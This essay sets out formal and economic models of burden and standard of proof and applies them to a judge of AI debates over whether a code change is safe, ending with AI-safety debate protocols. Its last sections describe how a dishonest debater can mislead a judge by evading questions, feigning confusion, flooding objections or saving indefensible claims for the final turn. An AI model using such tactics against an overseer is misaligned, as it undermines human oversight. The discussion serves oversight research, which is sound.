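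Suppose engineers are discussing why a server crashed and how to repair it. They have three possible explanations (a software fault, a power cut and a damaged disk) and two possible repairs (restarting the server and reinstalling the system). The explanations exclude one another, as do the repairs, so preferred semantics allows six outcomes, each combining one explanation with one repair. The software fault and the power cut carry no burden of proof, restarting carries a light one, and the damaged disk and reinstalling carry heavy ones.

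Considered alone, the unburdened arguments allow either the software fault or the power cut. The engineers therefore discard the two outcomes that include the damaged disk, which leaves four. Adding the argument for restarting lets them discard the two that include reinstalling. They should restart the server, but they still don't know whether a software fault or a power cut caused the crash, because the burdens do not distinguish between these explanations. (The example has the same structure as one that Kampik and colleagues give with letters in place of explanations and repairs.)

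In this model, a burden leaves every attack in place and only helps the judge choose between outcomes that the whole graph already allows. Kampik and colleagues explain that a preference for one argument over another is different because it can cancel an attack, even when the result is not in doubt.

The method therefore has no effect under grounded semantics, which always gives exactly one outcome. Kampik and colleagues call such rules "burden agnostic". A judge who wants to use the method first has to adopt a less cautious rule that can give more than one outcome.

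Even preferred semantics can be too cautious. In one malpractice example, the doctor's expert cites a leading journal to argue that the doctor's treatment usually succeeds. The patient's expert replies that a better treatment exists. The court's expert objects that this reply relies on too little of the scientific literature. But the first expert's argument includes the claim that a single journal is enough, so it attacks this objection. The three arguments attack one another in a circle, and preferred semantics accepts none of them. It does not accept the doctor's liability either, because the first expert's argument attacks it.

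Kampik and colleagues think the doctor should be liable, since her diligence is in doubt and she has the burden of proving it. They recommend semantics that start from the largest sets of arguments without internal conflict. These allow three outcomes, each containing one of the experts' arguments, and two of them include her liability. If all three experts' arguments carry a burden of proof, only those two outcomes remain, so she is liable either way.

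This gives the legal result, but it gives up the idea of defence, on which grounded and preferred semantics both rely. In one of the remaining outcomes, the judge accepts both the court expert's objection and the doctor's liability, although the argument about the leading journal attacks both and no accepted argument answers it.

### Where the models disagree

The models differ on what a court has accepted when the party with the burden fails to meet it. Calegari and Sartor discuss a woman who shot a robber in her house. It remains uncertain whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away, so the prosecution fails to disprove self-defence. In the second pass of their model, the argument that she acted in self-defence is accepted. In Prakken and Sartor's 2011 model, the prosecution has a default burden, so balanced evidence leaves self-defence undecided.

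She is acquitted under both models, but only the second-pass labelling commits the court to the view that she acted in self-defence. In effect, Calegari and Sartor treat every burden as inverted, at least where somebody has made an undecided argument for the opposite conclusion. However, they use the word "inversion" for cases like the malpractice one, where one party has the burden on a conclusion and the other has it on a step towards that conclusion. The difference between the models is unimportant if the judge only has to announce a winner, but Prakken and Sartor's distinction seems worth keeping if the judge also has to report what the debate established.

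#### Doubt about an intermediate step

A larger disagreement is about what happens when a step towards the burdened conclusion is in doubt, such as whether the doctor followed the guidelines. Calegari and Sartor need to give her only one burden, to prove that she was diligent, because their second pass rejects her argument if any step it directly relies on is doubtful. In their example, a prosecution witness says that the accused did not act in self-defence. If the witness may be unreliable, the prosecution has not met its burden, even if nobody contradicts the testimony.

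In the 2011 model, the result depends on whether the doctor's burden passes down to the question of whether she followed the guidelines. If it does not, and all the competing arguments in the case are equally strong, the arguments about the guidelines defeat each other and remain undecided. The arguments about her negligence also remain undecided, because each relies on one of the guideline arguments and is attacked by an undecided argument. This leaves her liability undecided, so the patient, who has the burden on liability, loses, and the doctor's burden makes no difference to the verdict.

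Prakken and Sartor want the burden on an argument to pass down to the points that support it. In their example, a patient argues that an operation for appendicitis is not risky, which suggests that the doctor was negligent. The doctor replies that it was risky in his case because tests showed that he had bad circulation. He produces other tests that found nothing wrong with his circulation. Her point about his circulation supports her argument that she was not negligent, so they give that point an inverted burden too. If the two sets of tests balance, the judge must proceed as if his circulation was normal.

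By the same reasoning, she would bear an inverted burden of proving that she followed the guidelines. The court would then have to accept that she did not follow them, a result that Calegari and Sartor reach only after completion. But Prakken and Sartor only sketch how burdens pass from one statement to another and leave a formal rule for future work.

Kampik and colleagues' method requires the judge to place the burden directly on the intermediate step. Under preferred semantics, the guidelines case has two outcomes. Either the doctor followed the guidelines and is not liable, or she did not and is liable. If only her argument for diligence carries a burden, the unburdened arguments are still consistent with her having followed the guidelines, so neither outcome can be discarded. If all three of her arguments carry a burden, including the one that she followed the guidelines, only the outcome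 in which she is liable remains.

The disagreement arises partly because an intermediate step can be doubtful without affecting the conclusion. Kampik and colleagues use such a case to criticise a later two-pass model, which Calegari, Riveret and Sartor present in *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*. The example Kampik and colleagues give is abstract, but the merge debate can provide a concrete one. Suppose two logs conflict over which of two processes held the lock at noon, but the lock was not free in either case. Side B says that it was free, which would defeat side A's argument that the lock protected the data at noon. A's argument would defeat B's argument that something may have corrupted the data then. A has the burden of persuasion on whether the lock protected the data.

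Grounded semantics leaves everything undecided, because neither log prevails over the other. The second pass then resolves this doubt against A by rejecting its argument and accepting that something may have corrupted the data. Yet the claim that the lock was free is false whichever log is right. Preferred semantics allows one outcome for each log, and A's argument is accepted in both, so the judge does not need the burden of proof to decide. Kampik and colleagues seem to be right about this case, because a party should not lose when the judge is unsure only about something that would not change the answer.

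Kampik and colleagues also object that the two-pass model lets a self-defeating argument win. Suppose a burdened argument's only attacker also attacks itself. The attacker is undecided after the first pass, so the second pass rejects the burdened argument. Under the semantics they favour, the judge ignores the attacker and accepts the burdened argument.

Their approach requires the judge to consider every outcome of the whole graph, and a long debate can have a very large number of outcomes. The two-pass model requires only the grounded labelling and a check on the arguments that labelling leaves undecided. When a debate's arguments rarely form cycles, the two approaches will often agree, because few arguments will be undecided.

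### The two stress runs

The merge debate has one true deadlock, between A3 (a stress run found no fault) and B3 (another run found a fault). The table applies the 2011 model to these two arguments, assuming equal weights and a margin of 0.

| Side with the burden | Kind of burden | A3 | B3 | Who loses the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, to show that the change is safe | Default | undecided | undecided | A |
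| A, to show that the change is safe | Inverted | out | in | A |
| B, to show that the change is unsafe | Default | undecided | undecided | B |
| B, to show that the change is unsafe | Inverted | in | out | B |

The kind of burden depends on whose claim opened the debate. If A opened by claiming that the change is safe, A has a default burden. If the judge assigns the burden to B instead, B has an inverted burden. These roles are reversed if B opened by claiming that the change is unsafe. The two-pass model ignores this distinction and gives the labels in the rows for inverted burdens. Kampik and colleagues' method does the same under preferred semantics but leaves both runs undecided under grounded semantics.

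If the judge considers B3 stronger, B3 is in and A3 is out in every row. With a margin of 0, the burden matters only when the judge cannot rank the two runs.

An inverted burden on B would also decide the wider question of whether the change is safe. A1, the argument from the tests, is out because nobody answered B2. But A3 would now be in, and a claim needs only one justified argument, so the judge would have to accept that the change is safe. B2 would not prevent this, because in the graph it attacks only A2, the argument about the lock. If side B thinks that releasing the lock too early is itself dangerous, it should also use B2 as an argument against safety.

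None of this changes the label of B2, even if side B has the burden of persuasion.

- In the 2011 model, the burden affects whether an attack succeeds, and nobody has attacked B2.
- In the two-pass model, B2 is in after the first pass and keeps that label in the second.
- In Kampik and colleagues' method, B2 belongs to every outcome under preferred semantics, so choosing between outcomes cannot remove it.

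The 2011 model has one way to reject an unattacked argument. When the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, it automatically generates an attack on any argument whose weight is below a set minimum. But this rule is part of the standard of proof and works the same way whether or not the parties' arguments balance.

A burden on side B would start to matter if side A merely denied B2, saying without evidence that the lock does not open too early. In the 2011 model, the judge could give this denial a weight of 0.1 and B2 a weight of 0.6, and B2 would still be in. The two-pass model has no weights, only a record of which arguments the judge prefers. If the judge stated no preference between B2 and the denial, both would be undecided after the first pass, and the burden on B would then put B2 out. Completing the labels would then put A2 and A1 back in.

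Side A therefore loses the issue if it stays silent, even though it could win with one unsupported sentence. If the turn limit prevented A from adding even that sentence, B2 would stand no matter which side the judge had given the burden of persuasion.

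## How strong the proof must be and who should carry the burden

Unlike a burden of persuasion, a standard of proof can rule out an unanswered argument if it requires a minimum strength. Many formal standards set no minimum and only compare an argument with opposing ones, so an unopposed argument easily meets them.

### Grading arguments by their form

Freeman and Farley (1996), in *A Model of Argumentation and Its Application to Legal Reasoning*, made the burden of proof a key element in a computer model of legal disputes. In their model, the burden sets the level of support a claim needs. According to Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens*, it also limits the players' moves and determines when the dispute ends and who wins.

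*Argumentation and Standards of Proof* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) grades the support an argument provides by the rule behind it. An argument is valid if the rule's premises guarantee its conclusion, strong if they usually lead to it, and credible if they give only some reason for it. Reasoning backwards from an effect to a possible cause gives a weak argument. Each standard of proof requires at least one argument of a certain grade that the other side cannot defeat on the available data.

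| Standard | Lowest grade that will do | What must be true of the other side's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | Weak | Nothing |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Weak | They weigh less |
| Dialectical validity | Credible | They all fail |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Strong | They all fail |
| Beyond doubt | Valid | They all fail |

In the merge debate, A1 relies on the rule that a program which passes all its tests is usually safe. That makes A1 a strong argument, so it would prove safety beyond reasonable doubt if side B never answered it. The argument "the lock works because an experienced engineer wrote it" is only credible, so it could reach dialectical validity at most, even if B never answered it. This limit is useful because it depends on the argument rather than the opponent. But someone has to decide which rules "usually" hold, and a debater would presumably claim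 that all of its own do.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also tried to match standards of proof with Dung's semantics. They suggest that an argument in the grounded extension is beyond doubt, one in every preferred outcome is beyond reasonable doubt, and one in only some preferred outcomes has a scintilla of evidence. No status in Dung's semantics matches the balance of probabilities, because his graphs don't show how strong each argument is. On this reading, each of the two stress runs has a scintilla of evidence, while B2 is beyond doubt only because side A did not reply to it.

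### What holds when nobody speaks

In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) object that most formal models leave out whether anyone has questioned or conceded a statement. Suppose one side has argued from an expert's opinion and the other side has not yet replied. Whether the conclusion is acceptable depends on whether silence counts as consent to the premises. In their model, Carneades, the answer for each premise depends on which of three types it belongs to.

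An ordinary premise always needs support. An assumption holds until someone questions it. An exception blocks the argument, but only once there is enough evidence for it. A2, the argument that a lock prevents concurrent writes, depends on the lock staying closed for long enough. The table shows what happens to A2 if we classify that condition as an ordinary premise, an assumption or an exception.

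| Type of premise | Nobody comments | B asks about it, and nobody gives evidence | B gives evidence, and A does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise: the lock stays closed long enough | A2 fails | A2 fails | A2 fails |
| Assumption: the lock stays closed long enough | A2 stands | A2 fails | A2 fails |
| Exception: the lock opens too early | A2 stands | A2 stands | A2 fails |

For Prakken and Sartor, by contrast, an assumption holds until there is evidence against it, so questioning it is not enough to defeat it.

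Gordon and colleagues choose between the types by looking at who can most easily supply the evidence. In an argument from expert opinion, they treat the expert's credibility as an assumption, so the side relying on her must defend it if anybody asks. They treat her unreliability as an exception, because it is easier to find an occasion when she was unreliable than to prove there was none. The same reasoning would make the lock's early release an exception, because one line of code might reveal it, whereas showing that the lock is never released early means checking every path through the program.

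Carneades then works out which statements are acceptable. An argument is "defensible" if all its premises hold, and a statement is acceptable if the defensible arguments for and against it meet its standard of proof. The 2007 version has three standards:

- Scintilla of evidence requires at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- Best argument requires a defensible argument for the statement that has priority over every defensible argument against it.
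- Dialectical validity requires a defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

Gordon and colleagues do not claim that any of these three standards adequately models a legal standard. An unopposed argument whose premises hold satisfies all three, because there is no opposing argument for it to outrank. In this version, raising the standard therefore does not protect against an unanswered argument, so the protection has to come from the types of premises. If the judge treats B2's claim about the lock as an ordinary premise, B must support it even if A says nothing.

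### Adding weights and thresholds

Gordon and Walton's later version comes closer to the legal standards. The audience, which in a trial is the judge or jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. For a given statement, let P be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for it, and C the weight of the strongest applicable argument against it, or 0 if there is none. The four standards are as follows.

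- Scintilla of evidence: at least one applicable argument supports the statement.
- Preponderance of the evidence: P > C.
- Clear and convincing evidence: P > C, P > α and P − C > β.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: all the conditions for clear and convincing evidence, and C < γ.

Gordon and Walton let the rules of each dialogue set the three thresholds. To see how the standards differ, suppose α is 0.6, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.2, and the statement is "the change is safe".

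| Best argument for safety | Best argument against | Highest standard met |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Scintilla of evidence |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | Preponderance |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Clear and convincing |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| 0.05 | none | Preponderance |
| 0.7 | none | Beyond reasonable doubt |

In the third row, the argument for safety is strong enough and far enough ahead, but the argument against it is too strong to ignore. The last two rows apply to unanswered arguments. Under the preponderance standard, a nearly worthless argument wins if nobody opposes it. The higher standards reject it because its weight is below α. They still accept an unopposed argument of moderate weight, so a judge who relies on α must be able to tell a weak argument from a plausible one without the opponent's help.

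Because only the greatest weight on each side counts, ten weak objections count for no more than the strongest one. This removes much of the reward for flooding, at least when the objections are arguments against the statement itself. But three independent pieces of good evidence also count for no more than one. Gordon and Walton do not add weights together because arguments are rarely independent, and they leave it to the audience to judge how several arguments combine. In an example they borrow from Prakken, the agreement of two witnesses weakens the case because they belong to a group whose members confirm each other's false statements more often than their true ones. A judge should be similarly careful with two favourable code reviews by copies of the same model.

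### When the standard has to change during the dispute

Self-defence in criminal trials is difficult to model in Carneades because the accused must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Self-defence therefore starts as an exception to the argument for punishment. Suppose each side has produced a witness, and neither "self-defence" nor "no self-defence" meets its standard of proof. The exception does not apply because nobody has established it, so the result in the model is a conviction despite the reasonable doubt.

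Gordon and Walton avoid this by turning the exception into an ordinary premise, "there was no self-defence", once the accused has met the burden of production. Prakken and Sartor object that the user must then represent the same case differently at different stages. They also point out that the new premise needs an argument of its own. If the prosecution merely discredits the accused's only witness, it still has no argument that the accused did not act in self-defence, so it loses.

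The same thing could happen in the merge debate. Suppose the judge requires A to establish that the lock stays closed long enough once B has stated B2. A then shows that B was reading an old version of the code. This defeats B2, but A still loses the point because A has offered no positive argument about the lock.

Prakken and Sartor also object that a standard of proof applies only to a statement that somebody has the burden of proving. The law first decides which of two opposite statements somebody must prove, then sets a standard for that statement alone. Carneades gives every statement a standard and counts the burden of persuasion as met when the statement is acceptable. If self-defence is acceptable at the end of the trial, the model implies that the accused has met a burden of persuasion that the law never gave him.

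Gordon and colleagues had partly anticipated these problems in their 2007 Carneades paper. They keep self-defence as an exception and change its standard of proof instead. Once the accused has produced evidence, self-defence is acceptable unless the best argument against it has priority over the best argument for it. If two witnesses disagree about self-defence and nobody has ranked one above the other, the accused is therefore acquitted. In a civil case, the same evidence would leave self-defence unproven. Gordon and colleagues cite O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder but lost a civil case about the same killings.

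This removes the need to rewrite the premise but does not solve the problem of the discredited witness. If there is no argument against self-defence, none can have priority, so self-defence remains acceptable even when the evidence for it has been discredited. Gordon and colleagues admit that such cases "can require some thought". They leave changes of proof standard to the rules of procedure, which Carneades does not define. That is reasonable, but a debate judge who uses the model must then write those rules.

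The proof standard for an intermediate statement can also decide the case. Suppose the two stress runs are equally strong evidence for and against a fault in the program, and B argues that this fault makes the change unsafe. A also has a favourable report from an outside reviewer. Under the best-argument standard, B has not established the fault, so Carneades drops B's argument and the reviewer's report establishes that the change is safe. Under grounded semantics, B's argument would be undecided and could keep the reviewer's argument undecided.

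Some logicians think an argument with an uncertain premise should still be able to interfere with other arguments, as a "zombie" that is neither alive nor fully dead. Others, including Gordon and colleagues, find this counterintuitive. Once the judge has made B responsible for proving the fault, B's failure to prove it settles that step. This seems right if the judge had a good reason to make B responsible. But if the judge simply followed the wording of the question, A would gain a great deal from an accident.

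### What each mistake would cost

One good reason for demanding more proof from one side is that a mistake in its favour would do more harm. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of accepting it if it is false, and M the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pM. Accepting is therefore better if (1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as

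p > F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is how "preponderance of the evidence" is usually interpreted. If merging an unsafe change is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the threshold is 0.9, so the judge should merge only if the change is more than 90% likely to be safe.

Under this rule, the burden and the standard of proof are a single choice, because requiring a probability above 0.9 for "safe" is the same as letting "unsafe" win at 0.1 or more. If a claim starts at a probability of 0.5 and a good opponent (d = 0.9, f = 0.1) leaves it unanswered, its probability rises to 0.9, which reaches the threshold but does not exceed it. Silence from any weaker opponent would not be enough to justify the merge on its own.

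Gordon and Walton would object to the probabilities. They reject proposals to represent preponderance as 0.51 and proof beyond reasonable doubt as 0.81, mainly because people argue about facts precisely when they lack the statistics to calculate such numbers. A judge may be unable to tell 0.88 from 0.92 but still has to choose between merging and rejecting, and can at least use the rule to see which mistake to guard against and roughly how strongly.

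The rule also allows only two decisions, merging and rejecting. Suppose the judge could instead order a test that would show for certain whether the change is safe, and that the loss is 0.3 for running the test, 9 for merging an unsafe change and 1 for rejecting a safe one. Merging at once is then best only if the probability of safety is above about 0.97, and rejecting at once only if it is below 0.3. Between those values, the judge should order the test. At a probability of 0.9, merging and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.9, three times the loss from testing. A burden of proof is most useful when no such test is available or testing would take too long.

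#### When the rule changes behaviour

The calculation takes the cases as given, but a rule of proof may influence which cases arise. Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence for liability should be to maximise social welfare. Weaker requirements deter more harmful acts but also discourage useful acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. Kaplow finds that the factors that determine the best requirement are almost entirely different from those behind the preponderance rule.

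The preponderance standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not, can weaken deterrence. Suppose officials inspect 1,000 acts, of which 10 are harmful, and their test flags 90% of the harmful acts and 2% of the harmless ones. They flag 9 harmful acts and about 20 harmless ones, so a flagged act is only about 31% likely to be harmful. A court applying the standard would therefore never impose a penalty. But harmful acts may be rare only because people expect penalties, and they could become much more common if the court stopped imposing them.

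How strong the proof should be also depends on how cases come to light. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2011), Kaplow finds important differences between posting officials to watch for harmful acts, investigating after someone has observed a harmful act, and examining a random selection of acts. A company that debates every code change before merging it has a different problem from one that investigates changes only after a crash, because the crash is already evidence that something went wrong.

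Debaters who learn from the verdicts may also adapt to the rule. A judge who rejects every claim without conclusive evidence would discourage false claims, but also true ones that are hard to prove. For example, side B might stop reporting a fault it had seen only once and could not reproduce. Kaplow's results do not give a number for this setting, where the penalty is a lost debate and nobody has measured how debaters would respond.

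### Who can supply the evidence more cheaply

Economists have also studied the burden of proof as a way of getting evidence at low cost, as in Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997). In a simple model of this kind, both parties know what the evidence shows, the evidence is conclusive, and presenting it is costly. The party with the burden loses if nobody presents anything, so it presents the evidence when it is favourable and gives up when it is not. The other party never needs to present anything.

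Suppose the evidence favours A with probability p, and presenting it would cost A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. The expected cost is p × c_A if A has the burden and (1 − p) × c_B if B has it. A should carry the burden only if

p × c_A < (1 − p) × c_B.

This formula reflects two traditional reasons for giving a party the burden of proof, that its claim is unlikely to be true and that it can supply the evidence more easily. If 95% of code changes are safe, the side saying "unsafe" should carry the burden unless its evidence takes more than 19 times as much effort to present as the other side's. If the side saying "safe" carried the burden instead, it would have to present its evidence in 95 debates out of 100 to distinguish them from the other five.

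Every verdict in this model is correct, because the party with the burden stays silent only when the evidence is against it. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, instead considers parties who may lack evidence. They can withhold what they know but cannot fabricate anything, and an arbiter must decide what to infer when neither side proves its case. Shin finds that the party more likely to be well informed should carry the burden.

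One can see why from a simplified version. If the change is safe, let a be the probability that side A can prove it. If it is unsafe, let b be the probability that side B can prove that. When neither side offers proof, the probability that the change is safe is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

If A is better informed, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the absence of proof lowers the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.17, because A would probably have had proof if there were any. If a equals b, the absence of proof doesn't change the probability, and the decision depends only on the prior probability and the consequences of error.

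### Two debaters without a plaintiff

When courts decide who should carry the burden of proof, they can usually start from the fact that the plaintiff chose to sue. The plaintiff wants the court to change something, and the prospect of having to prove the case deters some people with weak claims. Neither applies when a judge tells two AI systems to argue for opposite answers. A debater assigned the answer "safe" may have to defend it even if it has found a fault, so a burden of proof cannot deter it from bringing a weak case.

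The wording of the question is also a poor way to decide who should carry the burden, as a plaintiff does in court. "Is the change safe?" and "Is the change unsafe?" ask for the same information, but a rule that gives the burden to whoever defends the main claim would put it on a different side for each wording. Speaking order is just as arbitrary. It is better to attach the burden to an answer, such as "safe", before assigning the answers to the debaters. Whichever system is assigned that answer then carries the burden, and the standard stays the same if the debaters swap places.

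For some questions, neither answer is a better default. If the debaters disagree about which of two textbook proofs is correct, and nobody will act on the verdict before checking it, assigning a burden of proof would mostly hide the judge's uncertainty. The judge could instead report that the arguments balance. If a training procedure requires a winner, tossing a coin would at least not teach the debaters that one kind of answer is safer to defend.

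When the debaters are copies of one model with the same files and tools, they know the same things at the start, so a judge cannot place the burden on one of them for being better informed. But the two sides can still have different chances of proving their cases. In Shin's setting, a and b may differ simply because it is easier to show a fault than to show that there are none.

Suppose a copy could prove safety for 20% of safe changes and prove danger for 70% of unsafe ones. If neither side proves anything, a change that was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand is 73% likely to be safe. If the two mistakes are equally bad, this favours placing the burden of proof on the side arguing "unsafe". But 73% is not enough to merge the change if the threshold is 90%.

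Unequal access can also result from the debate's design. If only A can read the program's logs, A should probably have to produce them. The judge might do better to give both sides the logs, which would remove this reason for putting the burden on A and let B look for evidence that A would rather leave out.

The economic models assume that nobody can fake evidence. That assumption is harder to satisfy here, because a debater can misdescribe the code or invent a plausible fault. The judge can make faking harder by requiring debaters to cite a particular line or log entry that a program can check.

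The simple cost model also counts only the effort of presenting evidence that a party already has. Searching the code may take most of an AI debater's effort, and side B has to search whether or not there is a fault. Placing the burden on "unsafe" would then save much less than the figures of 95 and 5 suggest, because B would be searching in all 100 debates. Copies presumably use the same resources for each hour of searching, but they may need very different numbers of hours.

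#### The side saying "safe"

The usual argument for placing the burden on "safe" is that a bad merge can damage data for everyone who uses the program, while rejecting a good change often just means waiting. In an identical debate about a hobby project, the two errors might be equally bad, because the author can undo the merge in a minute. A judge therefore needs to know what will happen after the verdict, and neither the graph nor the debaters' knowledge includes this.

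The fact that errors would do serious harm does not by itself settle who should carry the burden of proof, as a larger example shows. Suppose a company debates 1,000 changes, of which 950 are safe. Side A can prove safety for 70% of the safe changes, and side B can demonstrate a fault in 60% of the unsafe ones. For simplicity, suppose neither side can prove anything false.

| Who carries the burden | Mistakes | Total cost if a bad merge costs 9 | Total cost if a bad merge costs 20 |
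|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | The company rejects 285 safe changes. | 285 | 285 |
| "Unsafe" | The company merges 20 unsafe changes. | 180 | 400 |

Even when merging an unsafe change is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, putting the burden of proof on "safe" does more harm overall than putting it on "unsafe", because so many safe changes are hard to prove safe. The error-cost rule gives the same answer. Of the 305 changes that neither side can prove safe or unsafe, 285 are safe, so the probability that such a change is safe is about 0.93. This is above the threshold of 0.9 that applies in this case, but below the threshold of about 0.95 that applies when merging an unsafe change is 20 times as bad as rejecting a safe one.

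A company could also divide the burdens, much as criminal law does with self-defence. B would have to point to a specific fault and give some evidence for it, and A would then have to persuade the judge that the fault is harmless or absent. B would go first because it is easier to show a fault than to show that there is none, and the judge would still resolve doubt about a credible fault in favour of caution. This works less well when B suspects a fault but cannot locate it, so the company might use it only for changes where a missed fault would be easy to repair.

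Over-caution also does harm that a count of delayed merges leaves out. If the change repairs a security hole, rejecting it leaves every user exposed to the old fault. Suppose a wrong rejection therefore does 6 units of harm, while a bad merge does 3 because the engineers can quickly reverse it. The threshold for merging falls to 3/9, or about 0.33, and the side saying "unsafe" should carry the burden, even if both debaters make the same arguments as before.

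## What AI debate protocols assume about unchallenged claims

Designers of debate protocols for AI systems rarely mention the burden of proof, but every protocol needs a rule about claims that nobody challenges. A human judge can check only a few statements in a long technical debate, and in most of these protocols the judge accepts the rest because the opponent had a chance to object.

### One line of argument

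In the protocol Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater who changes its answer loses. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska as a destination, Bob replies with Bali, and Alice then says she meant Hawaii. Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska and Alice has stopped defending Alaska.

Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. Their focus is the end of training, when each debater opens with the best answer it has. A well-trained Alice who knew about Hawaii would have said so at the start, and the rule gives her a reason to. It also keeps debates short, since each statement answers the last one and nobody lists every consideration about beaches and summer temperatures. Earlier in training, though, the rule penalizes a debater for correcting a mistake. Bob's victory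 also shows only that Alaska was a poor answer, so it isn't a good reason for the traveller to choose Bali.

In an example about counting prime numbers, the judge accepts undisputed counts without checking them. Alice states how many primes there are below some limit and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge checks whether that number is prime. For a range of about a million numbers this takes twenty rounds, and the judge otherwise only has to add and subtract.

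Nobody examines the halves that Bob doesn't challenge. This does no harm if Bob can always tell which half contains the error. But if he picks a half that Alice counted correctly, she can defend every later step and her false total stands. His silence about the other half then has the same effect as conceding it, even though the rules let him dispute only one.

### Three rules for judging a long sum

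In 2020 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the judge in such a debate still needs instructions, and argued that the obvious ones fail. In his example, the debaters add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. They are supposed to split the list in half, as Alice splits the range of primes, state a sum for each half, and let the opponent dispute one.

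Suppose the judge picks the answer that seems more likely to be true. A judge who distrusts the debaters sees many unverified sums and a few pairs that are easy to check, which is not enough to work out the total, so splitting the list does not help a debater. A judge who trusts the debaters expects the first one, if it can choose its answer, to usually choose the right one. The judge therefore believes it and regards the second debater's objections as probable lies. Exposing an error may not matter either, since the error might not affect the total. In both cases, the judge does not reliably punish false statements.

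Vanessa Kosoy defended honest judging in the same discussion. She suggested training the debaters on human debates first, so that they learn from more than their own wins and losses. She also suggested assigning the answers in advance, so that speaking first doesn't indicate who is right. Demski agreed that assigning answers greatly reduced his objections. Honest judging is therefore more promising for the merge debate, which has only two possible answers, than for an open question such as where to go on holiday.

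Demski's second rule treats a statement as true if nobody opposes it and as false if somebody refutes it, unless somebody refutes the refutation. He calls this a terrible rule because it rewards whoever has the last word, and he doesn't analyse it further. The rule amounts to a grounded labelling of the debate record, so the results on parity support him. But it has one merit over the other two rules, which is that it gives a debater a reason to state a sum for half the list, because an unopposed sum counts for something.

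Under the third rule, the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. The opponent may help the judge see this, and if nobody says anything false, the judge decides honestly. Demski liked this rule at first, but then imagined a debater who says the total of a list is 92 and refuses to add anything. The second debater says it is 91, with 50 for the first half and 41 for the second. The first replies that this is a lie but doesn't say where. The judge can't check either half, so neither debater has said anything recognisably false, and the first wins because first speakers are usually right. Splitting the list only gave the first debater more statements to attack.

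### Counting the turns that remain

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, replied with a rule under which the judge's treatment of unchallenged claims depends on how many turns remain. If no turns remain, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If N + 1 turns remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a further debate of length N.

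Suppose Demski's list has eight numbers, so each half has four. Defending the sum of four numbers takes one round, in which the debater states the sums of two pairs, the opponent disputes one, and the judge adds that pair. If the second debater gives the halves' sums as 50 and 41 while there is still time for such a round, and the first debater challenges neither figure, the judge can accept both and add them to get 91. If the debate ends as soon as the second debater has spoken, the first has no chance to challenge the figures, so they are only assertions.

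The debater who says only "92" no longer wins. Christiano explains that a debater who justifies its answer beats one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's. The debater who said "92" therefore has to dispute the 50 or the 41. Under the rules Christiano's team was using at the time, the debate then depends only on that figure, and the judge ignores the original disagreement about the total. In a later version, the debaters return to the total afterwards, and a debater who made an untenable claim about it is penalized.

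Demski worried that debaters who know when the debate will end could save indefensible statements for the last turn. He suggested ending the debate at a random time, so that the expected time remaining is always the same. Christiano's rule already removes most of the incentive, because a statement in the last turn gets no more credit than the judge would give it anyway. If a debater ends with "X because Y and Z", the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all evident.

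In the formula for silence, this rule treats d, the chance that a false claim draws a refutation, as high when the opponent has time to reply and as equal to f when it doesn't. Grounded semantics and a fixed starting score each make one assumption for the whole debate.

It is less clear what the judge may conclude from a statement that a debater could defend for N rounds, and Christiano describes this as essentially the open research question. Debaters who halve a list of 1,024 numbers each round need nine rounds to get from the total down to pairs. If only three rounds remain, they can get no further than groups of 128 numbers, which the judge cannot add. A wrong total might then be as easy to defend as the right one, so an opponent's silence is weak evidence that the total is correct. The number of rounds needed to check a sum can be calculated, but nobody knows how many it would take to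 settle whether a lock works.

Christiano also accepts that his assumption is false at the start of training, when debaters miss obvious errors. Even at the end of training, he claims only that neither debater expects to win by a significant margin in a debate of length N. An opponent with that expectation may not challenge a claim it knows to be false.

### Conceding or challenging

A rule about unanswered claims is of little use if the judge cannot tell which claims are unanswered. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this problem in *Writeup*, which covers debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, mostly on tricky physics questions. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with another question, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked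 whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and demanded an explanation of something else.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. Both debaters support their position with two to four short claims, and each then lists objections to the other's claims. The other debater has to concede or challenge every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at. If either debater challenges any objections, the next round is about only one of them, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This makes flooding less useful, because only one objection goes forward. The team had not settled who should choose that objection, and let the dishonest debater choose it as a precaution.

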